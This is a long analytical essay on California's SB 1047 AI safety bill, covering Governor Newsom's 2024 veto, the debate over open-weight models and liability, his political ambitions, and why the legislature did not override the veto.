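A company that spent $150 million training a model and then published the weights would have had all the bill's duties, including safety tests and annual audits. But it would not have needed a way to switch off other people's copies, because the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Press coverage tended to leave out that limit. The Chronicle wrote of "kill switches", and Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quoted the requirement to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

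The company's responsibility for modified copies is harder to determine. Suppose a stranger downloads the model, spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to strip out its safeguards, and uses it to attack a power grid. He would have become the responsible developer himself only if he had spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power. Read literally, the bill's clause on fine-tuned copies also leaves out one altered so cheaply. Even so, the company's lawyers could not have promised that it was safe from liability. Before release, it would have had to assess whether its original model could materially enable such an attack, and a court might well have asked whether it had considered how easily a stranger could remove the safeguards.

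Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made the open-source case most persuasively. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call after the veto that a developer could run all the proper safety tests and still be liable when someone else modified the model. He compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that might go into something dangerous. Mozilla had worked on the bill with Wiener, and Surman said he favoured regulating AI, so his objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to any rules.

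The argument applies even if the bill doesn't cover small developers, because they depend on models that a few rich companies give away. A company can't take back a model after publishing its weights, and it would have faced some legal risk from every copy. If these companies had stopped publishing weights, start-ups and researchers would have had to rent access from them. In a statement quoted in LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*, Mozilla expressed fear of this concentration and said it would make AI "less safe".

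Supporters had a decent answer. The bill required reasonable care, so a developer that had tested its model properly and acted sensibly on the results would have had a good defence, contrary to what Surman implied. Nobody can recall a published model, which is a reason to check it more carefully before publishing. We also expect some care from people who sell raw materials for explosives. Supporters also thought opponents had frightened developers with false claims. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, which discussed an early version of the bill, mocked the escalating claims on Twitter that the bill would ban open-source AI, then all AI, then anything "more complicated than a toaster".

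Wiener's side sometimes overstated its case as well. According to the Chronicle, Wiener said the Attorney General would pursue only AI that caused catastrophic harm, but the final text let the Attorney General sue over some violations before anyone was hurt.

In Newsom's defense, developers who wrongly believe a law will ruin them may still stop publishing. But some of that fear came from the campaign against the bill, and a governor who accepted it as a reason for a veto would be rewarding opponents for exaggerating. Newsom was also better placed than anyone to reassure developers, since he would have appointed most of the board that approved the regulations.

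The effect would also have been delayed, because few models, if any, were large enough in September 2024 for the bill to cover. Users of Manifold, a prediction site that runs on play money, estimated a 61 percent chance that at least one open-source model would have met the threshold by January 2027. Newsom was therefore right that the bill could have discouraged some open releases, but these would have been a few future models from companies such as Meta, a much narrower effect than his phrase suggested. He seems not to have relied on this argument in the end, because his veto message does not mention open source.

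### Indecision, preparation or reassurance?

Newsom said he was undecided, and some of his other remarks are consistent with that. He repeated the extreme concerns to an audience that would rather not have heard them, and he played down the immediate threat to the industry. He also described the backstage argument with what sounds like real curiosity.

But everything specific he said about SB 1047 was critical. If he had been evenly torn, he would have had good reason not to say "chilling effect" in public, because opponents would have quoted it against him if he signed. Saying it made signing the bill more awkward and vetoing it easier.

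A later case supports this reading. In September 2025, while Wiener's narrower bill SB 53 awaited his decision, Newsom said he had an AI bill on his desk that "we think strikes the right balance" (*Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill*, 2025). He did not name the bill, but he signed SB 53 on 29 September and used almost the same words about it (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). He was evidently able to signal approval of a bill before announcing his decision. This is only one comparison, though, and he was more likely to favor SB 53 because the experts he had appointed after the 2024 veto helped shape it.

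If Newsom was preparing the public for a veto, the events of 17 September would have helped. He signed five AI bills that day, called them surgical, and presented SB 1047 as the outsized exception. After the veto, his spokesman defended him by citing the AI bills he had signed that month, including these five. Newsom's remark that SB 1047 was "not the last word" also anticipated the promise of further legislation that came with the veto.

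However, Newsom had reasons besides strategy to sign those bills when he did. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) quoted the chair of the Assembly Elections Committee, who pointed out that the general election was fewer than 50 days away. A law against election deepfakes would be of little use after the election, and Newsom told Lee that early voting had made the deepfake bills urgent. A powerful union backed the performers' bills, which had little to do with SB 1047.

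The remaining explanation is that Newsom was speaking to a room full of people from the technology business, and TechCrunch thought he "may have been playing to the crowd". The difference between his two conversations slightly supports this. On stage he dwelt on the danger to open-source developers and California's dominance, while to a newspaper with readers across the state he stressed how divided everyone was. But in May he had given a gathering that included labour leaders and academics much the same warning about California losing its lead, so he didn't invent the worry for the technology crowd, though it may have affected his emphasis.

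Newsom was probably leaning towards a veto by 17 September without having committed to one. If so, "undecided" was true but not very informative. The evidence that he was deliberately preparing the public for a veto is weaker, because he would have said and done most of the same things without such a plan.

### What observers expected

Before Dreamforce, many people thought the chance of a veto was about 50 percent. A user of the forum LessWrong thought a veto was less likely, pointing out in *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* that Newsom vetoed only about 15 percent of bills and that this one had not seemed very controversial among state politicians. Others replied that the usual rate was a poor guide to a bill that Nancy Pelosi had gone out of her way to denounce. One put the chance of a veto at about 80 percent and another at 60. The second admitted that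 his large bet on a veto was mostly an "emotional hedge", so that he would at least win something if the bill failed.

Newsom's remarks on 17 September changed the odds more than Pelosi's opposition appears to have. The bill's chances on Polymarket fell that day from 46 percent to 20 percent, which raised the odds of a veto from slightly better than even to 4 to 1. If his remarks caused the whole fall, bettors thought he was more than three times as likely to talk that way before vetoing the bill as before letting it become law.

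Other forecasters agreed. A few days later, a Manifold market called *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77 percent chance of a veto, 17 percent of a signature and 6 percent of the bill becoming law unsigned. Another Manifold market, based on a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, gave the bill a 23 percent chance. These estimates aren't independent, because forecasters copy one another.

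Journalists were more careful. TechCrunch said that Newsom's comments did not "look promising" for the bill, and the Chronicle wrote that he had "tipped his hand", but Lazzaro called the bill's fate "very much up in the air" on 19 September. *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), an analysts' briefing, reported on 18 September that he was undecided and concluded that signing the bill was unlikely to drive AI companies out of the state. Wiener, who had an interest in sounding hopeful, told reporters that Newsom's public statements about balancing innovation and regulation "align with SB 1047".

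After the veto, White and Korte called it one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year", in the article copied by meetrajeshwar. That somewhat overstates how predictable it was, because bettors had been almost evenly split two weeks earlier. Most of the LessWrong commenters who had expected a veto all along reasoned that Newsom wanted to be president, and so had more to fear from Pelosi and the technology industry than the legislators who had passed the bill did.

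## Did Newsom's national ambitions favour a veto?

Newsom was probably thinking about a future presidential campaign when he vetoed SB 1047. That gave him a reason to avoid a fight with technology donors, but it also gave him reasons to sign the bill. The argument that ambition led to the veto is plausible, but its supporters inferred it from his position and have no evidence of what he or his advisers said.

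### His prospects in September 2024

California limits governors to two four-year terms, as Mint's *Who is Gavin Newsom?* notes, and Newsom was nearly halfway through his second. He could not run for governor again and would leave office in January 2027, so any electoral pressure on him had to come from his ambitions for another office.

Many people expected that office to be the presidency, but in September 2024 the Democratic candidate was Kamala Harris, and Newsom was campaigning for her. On 10 September, the day after SB 1047 reached him, he spoke to reporters in Philadelphia after her debate with Donald Trump. He vetoed the bill five weeks before the election. KQED's *California Blinks* described his own presidential ambitions as "presumably on hold for the foreseeable future".

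How long Newsom's national ambitions stayed on hold depended on whether Harris won the 2024 election. If she won, she would almost certainly run again in 2028, and Newsom could hardly challenge a president from his own party. His next realistic chance would come in 2032, when he would be 65 and nearly six years out of office. If she lost, the 2028 nomination would be open, and he would leave office about a year before the first primaries, with time to campaign.

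The presidential race was close, so there was a good chance that Newsom would not need donors for his own presidential campaign for years, which slightly weakens the ambition argument. But the donors he might want later were already useful to Harris, and KQED reported that both she and Trump were seeking support from Silicon Valley's most powerful figures. Newsom could have wanted to avoid a quarrel with them for her sake. This is a guess, but it would explain the veto even if he was not thinking about his own campaign.

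### Why ambition might have led to a veto

After the veto, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that, with "presidential ambitions looming", Newsom "evidently found alienating these power brokers too politically costly". By "power brokers", he meant companies and investors such as Google, Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway.

A veto could have helped Newsom raise money for a presidential campaign. Candidates have to pay for staff and advertising long before anyone votes. In 2024, federal law limited what one person could give directly to a candidate to $3,300 per election, but it does not limit gifts to outside committees that support a candidate independently. One rich supporter can therefore fund months of advertisements, and can also introduce the candidate to hundreds of friends who each give the maximum. Several of the technology investors who wanted a veto were major Democratic donors,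 and they might support one of Newsom's rivals if he signed the bill. Few primary voters in New Hampshire or South Carolina would hear about a veto, and fewer still would base their vote on it.

The claims about money and voters are sound, but it is less clear that the donors would have stayed angry. A 2028 campaign would not begin in earnest until more than two years after his decision. By then SB 1047, if signed, would have been in force for some time, and if its supporters were right, start-ups would have noticed little difference. Investors would also have had larger concerns, such as taxes and which Democrat could win. Some of the Hollywood figures who asked Newsom to sign the bill had given him money too. Still, in September 2024, when technology donors were loudest, he may have feared losing them.

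Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious than Hashim. He wrote on thezvi that one or more of three things explained the veto: Newsom worried about the effect on innovation, the industry lobbied him successfully, or he did what he thought would help him become president. Mowshowitz was sure only that the official explanation was false, and he offered no evidence favouring any of the three.

Dean Ball, the researcher who had been sceptical of the bill, suggested that Newsom had probably announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers football game so that few people would notice. Mowshowitz agreed that Newsom wanted little attention, because the bill was popular. But Newsom's deadline was the next day, so by that weekend he could choose only between Sunday and Monday. Politicians also like to release awkward news quietly whether or not they hope to become president.

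Ambition is also hard to distinguish from the gratitude to old donors that Astral Codex Ten suspected, because Newsom might ask the people who helped him in 2021 for help again in 2027. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the biggest technology companies had become so rich and powerful that few American politicians would oppose them. If he is right, Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if he had felt no gratitude to donors and had planned to retire.

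### Why ambition might have led him to sign

Presidential candidates need achievements as well as money. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, he could have told Democratic voters, largely truthfully, that he had regulated the most powerful AI companies while Congress did nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that California's policies on carbon emissions, privacy and social issues had often influenced the rest of the country. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, thought that SB 1047 "would have spurred Congress to act". Newsom could then have claimed credit for a national standard.

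The bill's popularity also strengthened the case for signing, but only slightly, because so few voters had heard of it. Newsom would have had to publicise it himself, as candidates often do with their records.

An AI disaster could have drawn public attention to Newsom's veto. Hashim thought Newsom might have made "a grave miscalculation", because voters had indicated that they would hold him personally responsible for a future AI catastrophe. This risk is more serious for a governor with national ambitions, because the blame could end a presidential campaign rather than just embarrass him in retirement.

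Whether that was a good reason to sign depends on how likely he thought a disaster was. Suppose he gave himself a 15 percent chance of winning the nomination, and thought there was a 2 percent chance of a disaster before the primaries that would ruin him if he had vetoed the bill. A veto would then lower his chances by 0.3 percentage points. If signing drove away enough donors to lower them by one point, he would do better to veto. But if he put the chance of a disaster at 10 percent, a veto would lower his chances by 1.5 points, and he would do better to sign. These numbers are invented, and he surely made no such calculation. But a politician who believed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's warnings of catastrophe might have had a selfish reason to sign the bill.

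Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that a politician who had risen as far as Newsom had to ask himself, "How will I be judged today, tomorrow, in 5 or 10 years". He thought that this question had guided Newsom's decisions on many bills, and that Newsom hoped to be on the right side of history again.

Newsom's best-known political risk was probably his decision in 2004, as mayor of San Francisco, to let the city issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. Most Americans then opposed same-sex marriage, and some Democrats thought he had hurt the party. Within about ten years the decision had become one of his main political assets. He could have concluded that boldly signing SB 1047 would also look better with time, even if it annoyed powerful people at first.

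Kousser also gave a reason for a veto unrelated to donors. He said that he and many people in Sacramento could not predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry. With so many companies calling the bill dangerous, he said, "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". The legislature could send Newsom another AI bill the following year, but if a law he had signed drove companies away, his opponents would bring it up in every debate. An ambitious governor might be especially wary of that risk, but so might any governor who was unsure whether the bill was wise.

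### The vetoes of 2023

People had attributed Newsom's vetoes to his national ambitions before SB 1047. In October 2023, David Dayen wrote in The American Prospect that speculation had "run rampant" about whether Newsom was moderating his positions to prepare for a White House run. Newsom had just vetoed bills to decriminalise psychedelics, ban caste discrimination and give unemployment benefits to striking workers. Had he signed them, a Republican could have used any of them against him in a national campaign.

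Dayen thought the number of vetoes was fairly normal. He put the share for 2023 at roughly one in five, compared with 14 percent in 2022 and 7.89 percent in 2021. The final share was lower, at about 15 percent (156 of 1,046 bills). In every year since 2004 except 2021, California's governor had vetoed at least 10 percent of the bills he received.

Those years include Jerry Brown's last two terms, from 2011 to 2019. Like Newsom, Brown was a Democrat with a Democratic legislature, but he was over 70 and had already run for president three times, most recently in 1992. He had no future campaign to protect, yet he also vetoed at least a tenth of the bills every year. Presidential ambitions are therefore not needed to explain Newsom's total in 2023. His unusual year was 2021, when he faced the recall.

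The choice of bills does not fit the theory very well either. Newsom vetoed a $35 limit on monthly insulin co-payments, which had passed both houses without a vote against it and matched the national party's priorities. Signing it would have been easier to defend in a presidential campaign than vetoing it. In the same session he signed a tax on guns, higher wages for fast-food workers and a law making large companies disclose their carbon emissions. All three might appeal to Democratic primary voters, but they were not a move to the centre.

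Newsom blamed many of the 2023 vetoes on cost. Dayen doubted this in some cases, such as a plan for climate-resistant schools that would have cost at most $10 million in a state with a budget of about $300 billion. Newsom's stated reasons were therefore not always convincing, which is a reason to read his message on SB 1047 with some care. But a weak official reason is not evidence of what the real one was, and commentators in 2023 had been too quick to cite presidential ambition.

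The veto rate is evidence against the idea that Newsom's ambitions changed his general behaviour, but it does not rule out that they affected his decision on one prominent AI bill. A governor could veto the usual share of bills and still choose a few of those vetoes to please future donors.

### Preparing to run

Harris lost in November 2024, so the 2028 nomination is open. As of early December 2026, Newsom had not declared his candidacy. Russell reports in *Gavin Newsom says he'll decide in early January on whether to run* that Newsom told a Turkish news agency in November that he would decide in early January, when he leaves office. According to one party strategist, the first Democratic debate is due on 1 April 2027.

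Newsom has done most of what candidates do before they announce. He has a podcast, and in 2026 he published a memoir about his early career in politics and business. He has campaigned for other Democrats in New Hampshire, Nevada and South Carolina. Russell reported that he had $14.2 million in the bank as of October, more than any other likely candidate. Mint reported almost $7 million for his political action committee, possibly because it counted fewer accounts. But in November Polymarket bettors gave him only an 11 percent chance of the nomination, behind Jon Ossoff and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

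In September 2026 Newsom said he would not run for president if Harris did (Hiramoto, 2026, *Gavin Newsom says he won’t run for president if Kamala Harris runs*). According to Russell, he said their donors and supporters overlapped so much that they would split the vote and help other Democrats. He evidently considers donors when he plans his career, which supports the first step of Hashim's argument, although any serious candidate would almost certainly do the same.

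In recent remarks about AI, Newsom has been more welcoming to the industry's leaders than to its wish to avoid regulation. At a conference in San Francisco on 1 December, he said he would welcome back technology executives who had supported Trump if they stopped supporting him. Common Dreams' *‘Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!’*, citing Politico, adds that he raised the idea of bringing executives from leading AI companies into a future administration. He said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI deserved "a seat at the table" when the government wrote AI rules.

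The journalist Gil Durán took this as an advertisement to billionaires, and his mocking summary supplied the article's headline. But Newsom also called for stronger laws to make AI companies pay for harm their products cause, and joked that he "had more liability running a wine store". Investors had complained about liability more than almost anything else in SB 1047, so Newsom would have left liability out if he were simply telling technology donors what they wanted to hear.

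Newsom's wish to bring executives "back" also shows that the veto did not keep them. Many technology leaders moved towards Trump during and after the 2024 election, for reasons that had little to do with SB 1047. Newsom may still have hoped that the veto would secure the industry's loyalty.

### The billionaire tax

Newsom faced a clearer choice between wealthy donors and Democratic activists in 2026. That November, the healthcare workers' union SEIU-UHW sponsored Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the assets of about 200 California billionaires, mostly to pay for healthcare. Newsom tried to keep it off the ballot and then campaigned against it. Voters rejected it by 52.8 percent to 47.2, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

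In October he also endorsed Proposition 42, a rival measure banning new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property. Common Dreams' *Newsom Endorses Ballot Measure That Would Cancel Out Billionaire Tax* reported that a group financed by Google co-founder Sergey Brin and other billionaires was paying for the campaign. Proposition 42 passed with 52 percent of the vote, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*. Brin alone gave $102 million to defeat the billionaire tax, about seven times what Newsom had banked by October. A donor giving that much could transform a presidential campaign, though Brin had left California by then and Ro Khanna, the congressman who had opposed SB 1047, was calling him a Trump ally.

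Some of the tax's opponents had supported Newsom. Eric Schmidt, who had donated to the campaign against the recall, also gave heavily to the campaign against Proposition 40. Supporters of the tax paid for advertisements in five states that matter in presidential primaries, naming Schmidt, the venture capitalist Michael Moritz and the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen among Newsom's backers. In one advertisement, a narrator said Newsom had "turned his back on working Californians" and asked whether he would do the same to viewers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Backers of billionaire tax plan to attack Newsom in early presidential primary* (2026). Khanna, who is considering his own campaign, accused Newsom of taking orders from future donors.

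Newsom's opposition to the billionaire tax hurt him politically. The California Democratic Party, the state labour federation and Bernie Sanders all supported the tax, and Democratic primary voters are far more likely to have opinions about taxing billionaires than about SB 1047. A candidate thinking only of those voters would have supported the tax or kept quiet, so his opposition suggests that he gave more weight to something else.

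Newsom may have opposed the tax because of donors, but he may also have been concerned about the state budget. He argued that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. CBS News reported a Stanford study that found billionaires who had already left had removed about $540 billion, or 30 percent, of the wealth the tax was meant to reach. The teachers' union and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates also opposed the measure, and neither needs technology investors to fund a presidential campaign.

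His budget argument was open to dispute. The state's nonpartisan legislative analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars over several years and perhaps reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Gavin Newsom Targeted by Billionaire Tax Ads Planned for Five States*. On those figures, California would have gained more than it lost for a long time. Newsom also objected that nearly all the money would go to healthcare, leaving little for schools or housing.

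Meanwhile, he called for a national tax on billionaires (Cooper, 2026, *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California*). His donors could not avoid a federal tax by moving to Florida or Texas, so it could cost them more than Proposition 40. A cynic would answer that the donors could safely tolerate the proposal because Congress was unlikely to pass it. Both readings are reasonable, and his position on Proposition 40 does not help much in choosing between them.

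He also took the industry's side in a dispute that did not involve taxing donors. The New Republic's *Why Does Gavin Newsom Keep Helping the Oligarchs?* criticised him for pressing California's attorney general to settle with David Ellison, whose company wanted to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. Ellison had threatened to move Paramount's headquarters out of the state. The magazine concluded that Newsom would be a "billionaire-friendly president". The case also fits one of the explanations for his veto of SB 1047, that he is easily frightened by the prospect of employers leaving.

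### Ambition after the veto

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower AI safety law. If ambition made him avoid conflict with technology donors, it should have affected him more by then, with 2028 closer. While he was considering the bill, the Washington Examiner's *Newsom risks alienating Big Tech and Agriculture ahead of 2028* warned that signing could cost him important donors, much as Hashim had argued about SB 1047. SB 53 placed lighter requirements on companies, so the two decisions are not perfectly comparable, but the prospect of a campaign did not stop him from signing a law on frontier AI.

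His incentives had also changed by then. With Trump in the White House and opposed to state AI rules, Newsom could present a California law as an act of resistance. In August 2025, KQED's *Newsom’s Tightrope Walk Between AI Regulation and Silicon Valley Cash* described both this opportunity and the risk of upsetting his Silicon Valley supporters. By July 2026 he was talking about inequality caused by AI, which Kuang (2026), in *Newsom’s populist act*, called a popular issue to build his expected campaign on.

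Mowshowitz had anticipated something like this, writing after the veto that Newsom's incentives could change if AI became more important to voters and he no longer had to care as much about "certain particular interests". On this view, ambition favoured a veto in 2024, when few voters were paying attention to AI, and some regulation later, when more of them were. That may well be right, but ambition can then explain both a veto and a signature, and so can Newsom's own account that he disliked one bill and wanted a better one.

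The later evidence greatly strengthens the case that Newsom wanted to be president, and it shows that he was thinking about donors. It adds little to the case that he vetoed SB 1047 for their sake, because most of what he did in 2026 to help wealthy Californians also protected the state's tax base, which he had worried about since before the veto.

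## Why did the legislature not override the veto?

The legislature never voted on overriding Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The bill's supporters in the Assembly were six votes short of the required two-thirds, and California legislators had not overridden any governor since 1980. The custom of not overriding vetoes was probably the larger obstacle, because legislators let vetoes stand even on bills that had passed almost unanimously. This custom affected the fight over SB 1047 well before the veto, since everyone involved could expect Newsom's decision to be final.

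### The rule and the count

A California governor vetoes a bill by returning it with objections to the house where it began, which for SB 1047 was the Senate. Under Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, that house then reconsiders the bill. The bill becomes law if each house passes it again in a recorded vote with "two-thirds of the membership concurring" (Justia, *California Constitution*).

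An override requires two-thirds of all the members in each house, not just of those who vote. The California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California* (2017) sets the membership at 40 senators and 80 Assembly members, so an override takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly. If every member had voted the same way again, the override would have passed the Senate but fallen six votes short in the Assembly.

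An override needs 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so a member who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes no. SB 1047 received 48 votes there, which was 75 percent of the votes cast but only 60 percent of the seats. Sixteen members voted no, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 15 who did not vote, and one seat was vacant. Two members, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were absent through illness that day, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Ortega and Jacqui Irwin had voted for the bill in committee in June, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), but neither was among the 48. With both of them, supporters would still have needed four more votes.

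The Assembly passed the bill with 48 votes, from 46 of its 62 Democrats and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. An override needed six more votes, which could have come from the other 16 Democrats. But supporters also had to keep all 48, and some legislators who had been happy to send the bill to Newsom might not have been willing to vote against him in public.

The calendar made an override harder. Micheli (2025) explains in *Considering vetoed bills in California* that a joint rule gives the two houses 60 calendar days to consider a veto, not counting days when both are in recess. After the first year of a two-year session, that period extends into January, when members are back in Sacramento. But SB 1047 was vetoed near the end of the second year, and the constitution ends the session at midnight on 30 November. The legislature had gone home at the end of August, so it would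 have had to reconvene before that date, in an autumn when every Assembly seat and half the Senate's were up for election.

The veto of SB 1047 stood because the legislative session ended without a vote to override it. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) listed the bill as item 62 on 8 October, under the question of whether it should "become a law notwithstanding the objections of the Governor". The last entry in the bill's history still lists consideration of the veto as pending.

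### The last overrides

Accounts date California's last override to either 1979 or 1980, depending on whether they count only whole bills or also items in spending bills. According to *Data on California Veto Overrides*, by Chris Micheli, a lobbyist who also teaches law, the legislature overrode Jerry Brown's vetoes of two bills within 11 days in July 1979, and in February 1980 restored a spending item he had struck out. The Los Angeles Times counted four overrides in the eight months to March 1980, so the fourth was presumably another spending item.

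| Date | Governor | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | James Rolph | Economic measures | 11 overrides in one day |
| 1977 | Jerry Brown | Death penalty | Overridden |
| July 1979 | Jerry Brown | Retroactive pay rise for state employees | Overridden |
| July 1979 | Jerry Brown | Insurance sales by bank holding companies | Overridden |
| February 1980 | Jerry Brown | Spending item in SB 190 | Overridden |
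| 1984 | George Deukmejian | Bonds for school buildings | Senate voted to override, Assembly did not |
| 1994 | Pete Wilson | Deportation of prisoners | Senate voted to override, Assembly did not |
| 2012 | Jerry Brown | Local operation of state parks | Failed in the Senate |

The 1994 attempt came closest to succeeding. Wilson, a Republican, had vetoed a bill to deport illegal immigrants serving felony sentences. No legislator in either house had voted against the bill. The Senate voted 27 to 12 to override him, with exactly the number of votes required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wilson’s Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*. Minutes later, Republicans and a few Democrats in the Assembly refused to allow a debate on the override.

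In January 2012 the Republican senator Sam Blakeslee tried to override the veto of SB 356, which would have made it easier for cities and counties to take over state parks threatened with closure (Vassar 2012, *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override*). The attempt failed on a party-line vote of 13 to 22 (McGreevy, *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto*). The legislature had also held override votes in 1984 and 1994, so a 2024 CalMatters article was wrong to state that it had not attempted an override since 1979.

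There is no sign of an override attempt since SB 1047. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, shows that the Senate recorded "Veto sustained" in March 2026, without an override vote, on a Senate bill vetoed in October 2025. It also shows that the Assembly dropped another vetoed bill from its agenda in January 2026. More than two-thirds of the members of that house had voted for each bill when it last passed there. Newsom vetoed 120 more bills in 2026, bringing his eight-year total to just over 1,000, according to KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* (2026).

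### Popular bills that stayed vetoed

In 2024 Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received. According to CalMatters' analysis, 170 of the 189 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, so the legislature could have overridden those vetoes by repeating its earlier votes. About 96 percent of the vetoed bills had passed at least one house by that margin. SB 1047 was one of about a dozen that had a two-thirds majority in only one house.

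These figures make SB 1047's margins look less impressive. Two-thirds support is ordinary in California, because Democrats alone held more than two-thirds of both houses and many bills attract hardly any opposition. A vote of 48 to 16 would be a comfortable win in most legislatures, but SB 1047 was unusually divisive compared with the other bills Newsom rejected that year.

The legislature had a long record of letting vetoes stand before 2024, even when bills had passed by wide margins. All but 10 of the 66 bills Newsom vetoed in 2021 had passed both houses by two-thirds or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto*. By then, governors had issued 8,710 vetoes in four decades, and none had been overridden. In 2015, Governor Jerry Brown vetoed a bill to let terminally ill patients try experimental drugs, and the legislature did not override him, although the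 bill had passed by 76 to 2 and 40 to 0.

### Why legislators accept vetoes

Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, told CalMatters that legislators fear retaliation. He said an override makes a governor unhappy, and "unhappy governors tend to issue more vetoes", especially against members who voted for the override. Newsom would be deciding on bills for two more years, so legislators who wanted him to sign theirs in 2025 had a reason not to override him.

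The main precedent doesn't support the fear that Newsom would retaliate for an override by vetoing more bills, though the fear is reasonable. Brown vetoed fewer bills after the overrides of 1979 and 1980. In 1982 he rejected only 1.8 percent, the lowest share on record. But he was politically weak and had lost several times, so a stronger governor might react differently to a single defeat. Newsom also could not retaliate in this way against members leaving the legislature in November 2024, since they would have no more bills for him to veto.

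Party loyalty explains the rarity of overrides better in recent years than in earlier ones. Before 2012, no party had held two-thirds of both houses for almost eight decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once California’s governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision*. Democrats who wanted to override a Republican governor therefore needed Republican votes. Since then, Democrats have usually held two-thirds of both houses, but the governor has also been a Democrat. Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures* notes that a veto-proof majority matters most when the governor belongs to the other party. After the 2024 elections, only Kansas and Kentucky had a governor facing a veto-proof majority of the other party.

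Democratic legislatures have overridden Democratic governors, though, including Hawaii's in 2021 and the California legislature that overrode Brown. Sharing a party with the legislature didn't make Newsom reluctant to use his veto, either. Micheli told CBS News, in *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026), that Newsom had often had to keep a legislature of his own party "in check".

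The response to a veto can be mild, as it was when Newsom vetoed AB 1896 in 2026. The bill would have barred people who had worked to enforce federal immigration law from state and local government jobs, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas had backed it. *Newsom vetoes bills to block federal immigration agents from state employment* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill's author said "this fight is not over" but also applauded Newsom for signing other immigration bills. A spokesperson for Rivas thanked the Speaker's colleagues for the year's results. Neither mentioned an override in the quoted statements.

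Party loyalty would probably have helped Newsom more than usual on SB 1047. An override vote in October would have turned a disagreement among California Democrats into a public fight just before a presidential election, and Nancy Pelosi had already taken Newsom's side.

An override also needs the support of legislative leaders, who would have had to bring members back to Sacramento. Rivas had voted for SB 1047, although Lofgren and Eshoo had asked him to stop it. He declined to discuss overrides with CalMatters after the 2024 vetoes, and the Senate's leader, Mike McGuire, would not say when he might consider one. Earlier Senate leaders were also reluctant to override vetoes. In 2012 Darrell Steinberg said lawmakers should do so only on an issue of "great importance" and only if the Republican leader agreed it was necessary. His successor, Kevin de León, ruled out overriding any of the 2015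 vetoes, according to Adler, in *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?*.

John Pérez, a former Assembly Speaker, blamed term limits for moving power from the legislature to the governor. He told Adler that as Speaker he twice tried to override vetoes but lacked the votes. In Capital Public Radio's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?*, a shorter version of the story, he called the override a "legislative muscle" that can "atrophy through lack of use". Inexperienced members may well find a governor harder to resist, but term limits are at most a small part of the explanation. California voters did not adopt them until November 1990, more than ten years after the last successful override. In 2012 voters changed the limits so that members could serve longer in one house, and legislators have still not overridden a veto.

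The political scientist Thad Kousser told CalMatters that legislators are "happy to let the governor be the naysayer" and kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it themselves. A member can vote for a bill to please a union or a colleague without having to live with the law. Some members openly accept vetoes of their own bills. Juan Alanis, a Republican Assembly member, had a bill on homelessness and youth unemployment that passed the Assembly with 97 percent support and the Senate unanimously. When Newsom vetoed it over its cost, Alanis gave him credit for watching the budget and planned to try again the next year.

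All these motives are stronger because overrides have become rare. Vassar concluded in a 2017 book that California legislators and governors see an override vote as a significant insult. One more override would not amount to a revolt if the legislature overrode a few vetoes every year. Alanis thought that the legislature might get to use the power only so many times and should save it for issues such as public safety, but if every member saves it for something more important, the legislature will never use it.

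### How the custom affected the decision

To defeat SB 1047 in the legislature, opponents had to keep it below 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. Based on the final tallies, they would have had to change eight yes votes in the Assembly or ten in the Senate. Once the bill reached Newsom, they had to persuade only him. If he vetoed it, they would need to do little more to prevent an override, because 27 of the Assembly's 80 members could block one and 32 had not voted yes on the bill.

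Groups that had lost in both houses could therefore still get everything they wanted. The day after the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce described SB 1047 as an attempt to put "unworkable restrictions" on AI development (CalChamber, 2024). The legislature had rejected that argument twice in two days at the end of August. CalMatters (2025) wrote that Newsom usually gives cost or policy objections for his vetoes, but that he also blocks bills because powerful special interests oppose them. That is a reporter's judgement of his record and cannot show why he vetoed any particular bill, but lobbyists would have good reason to save their best effort for him.

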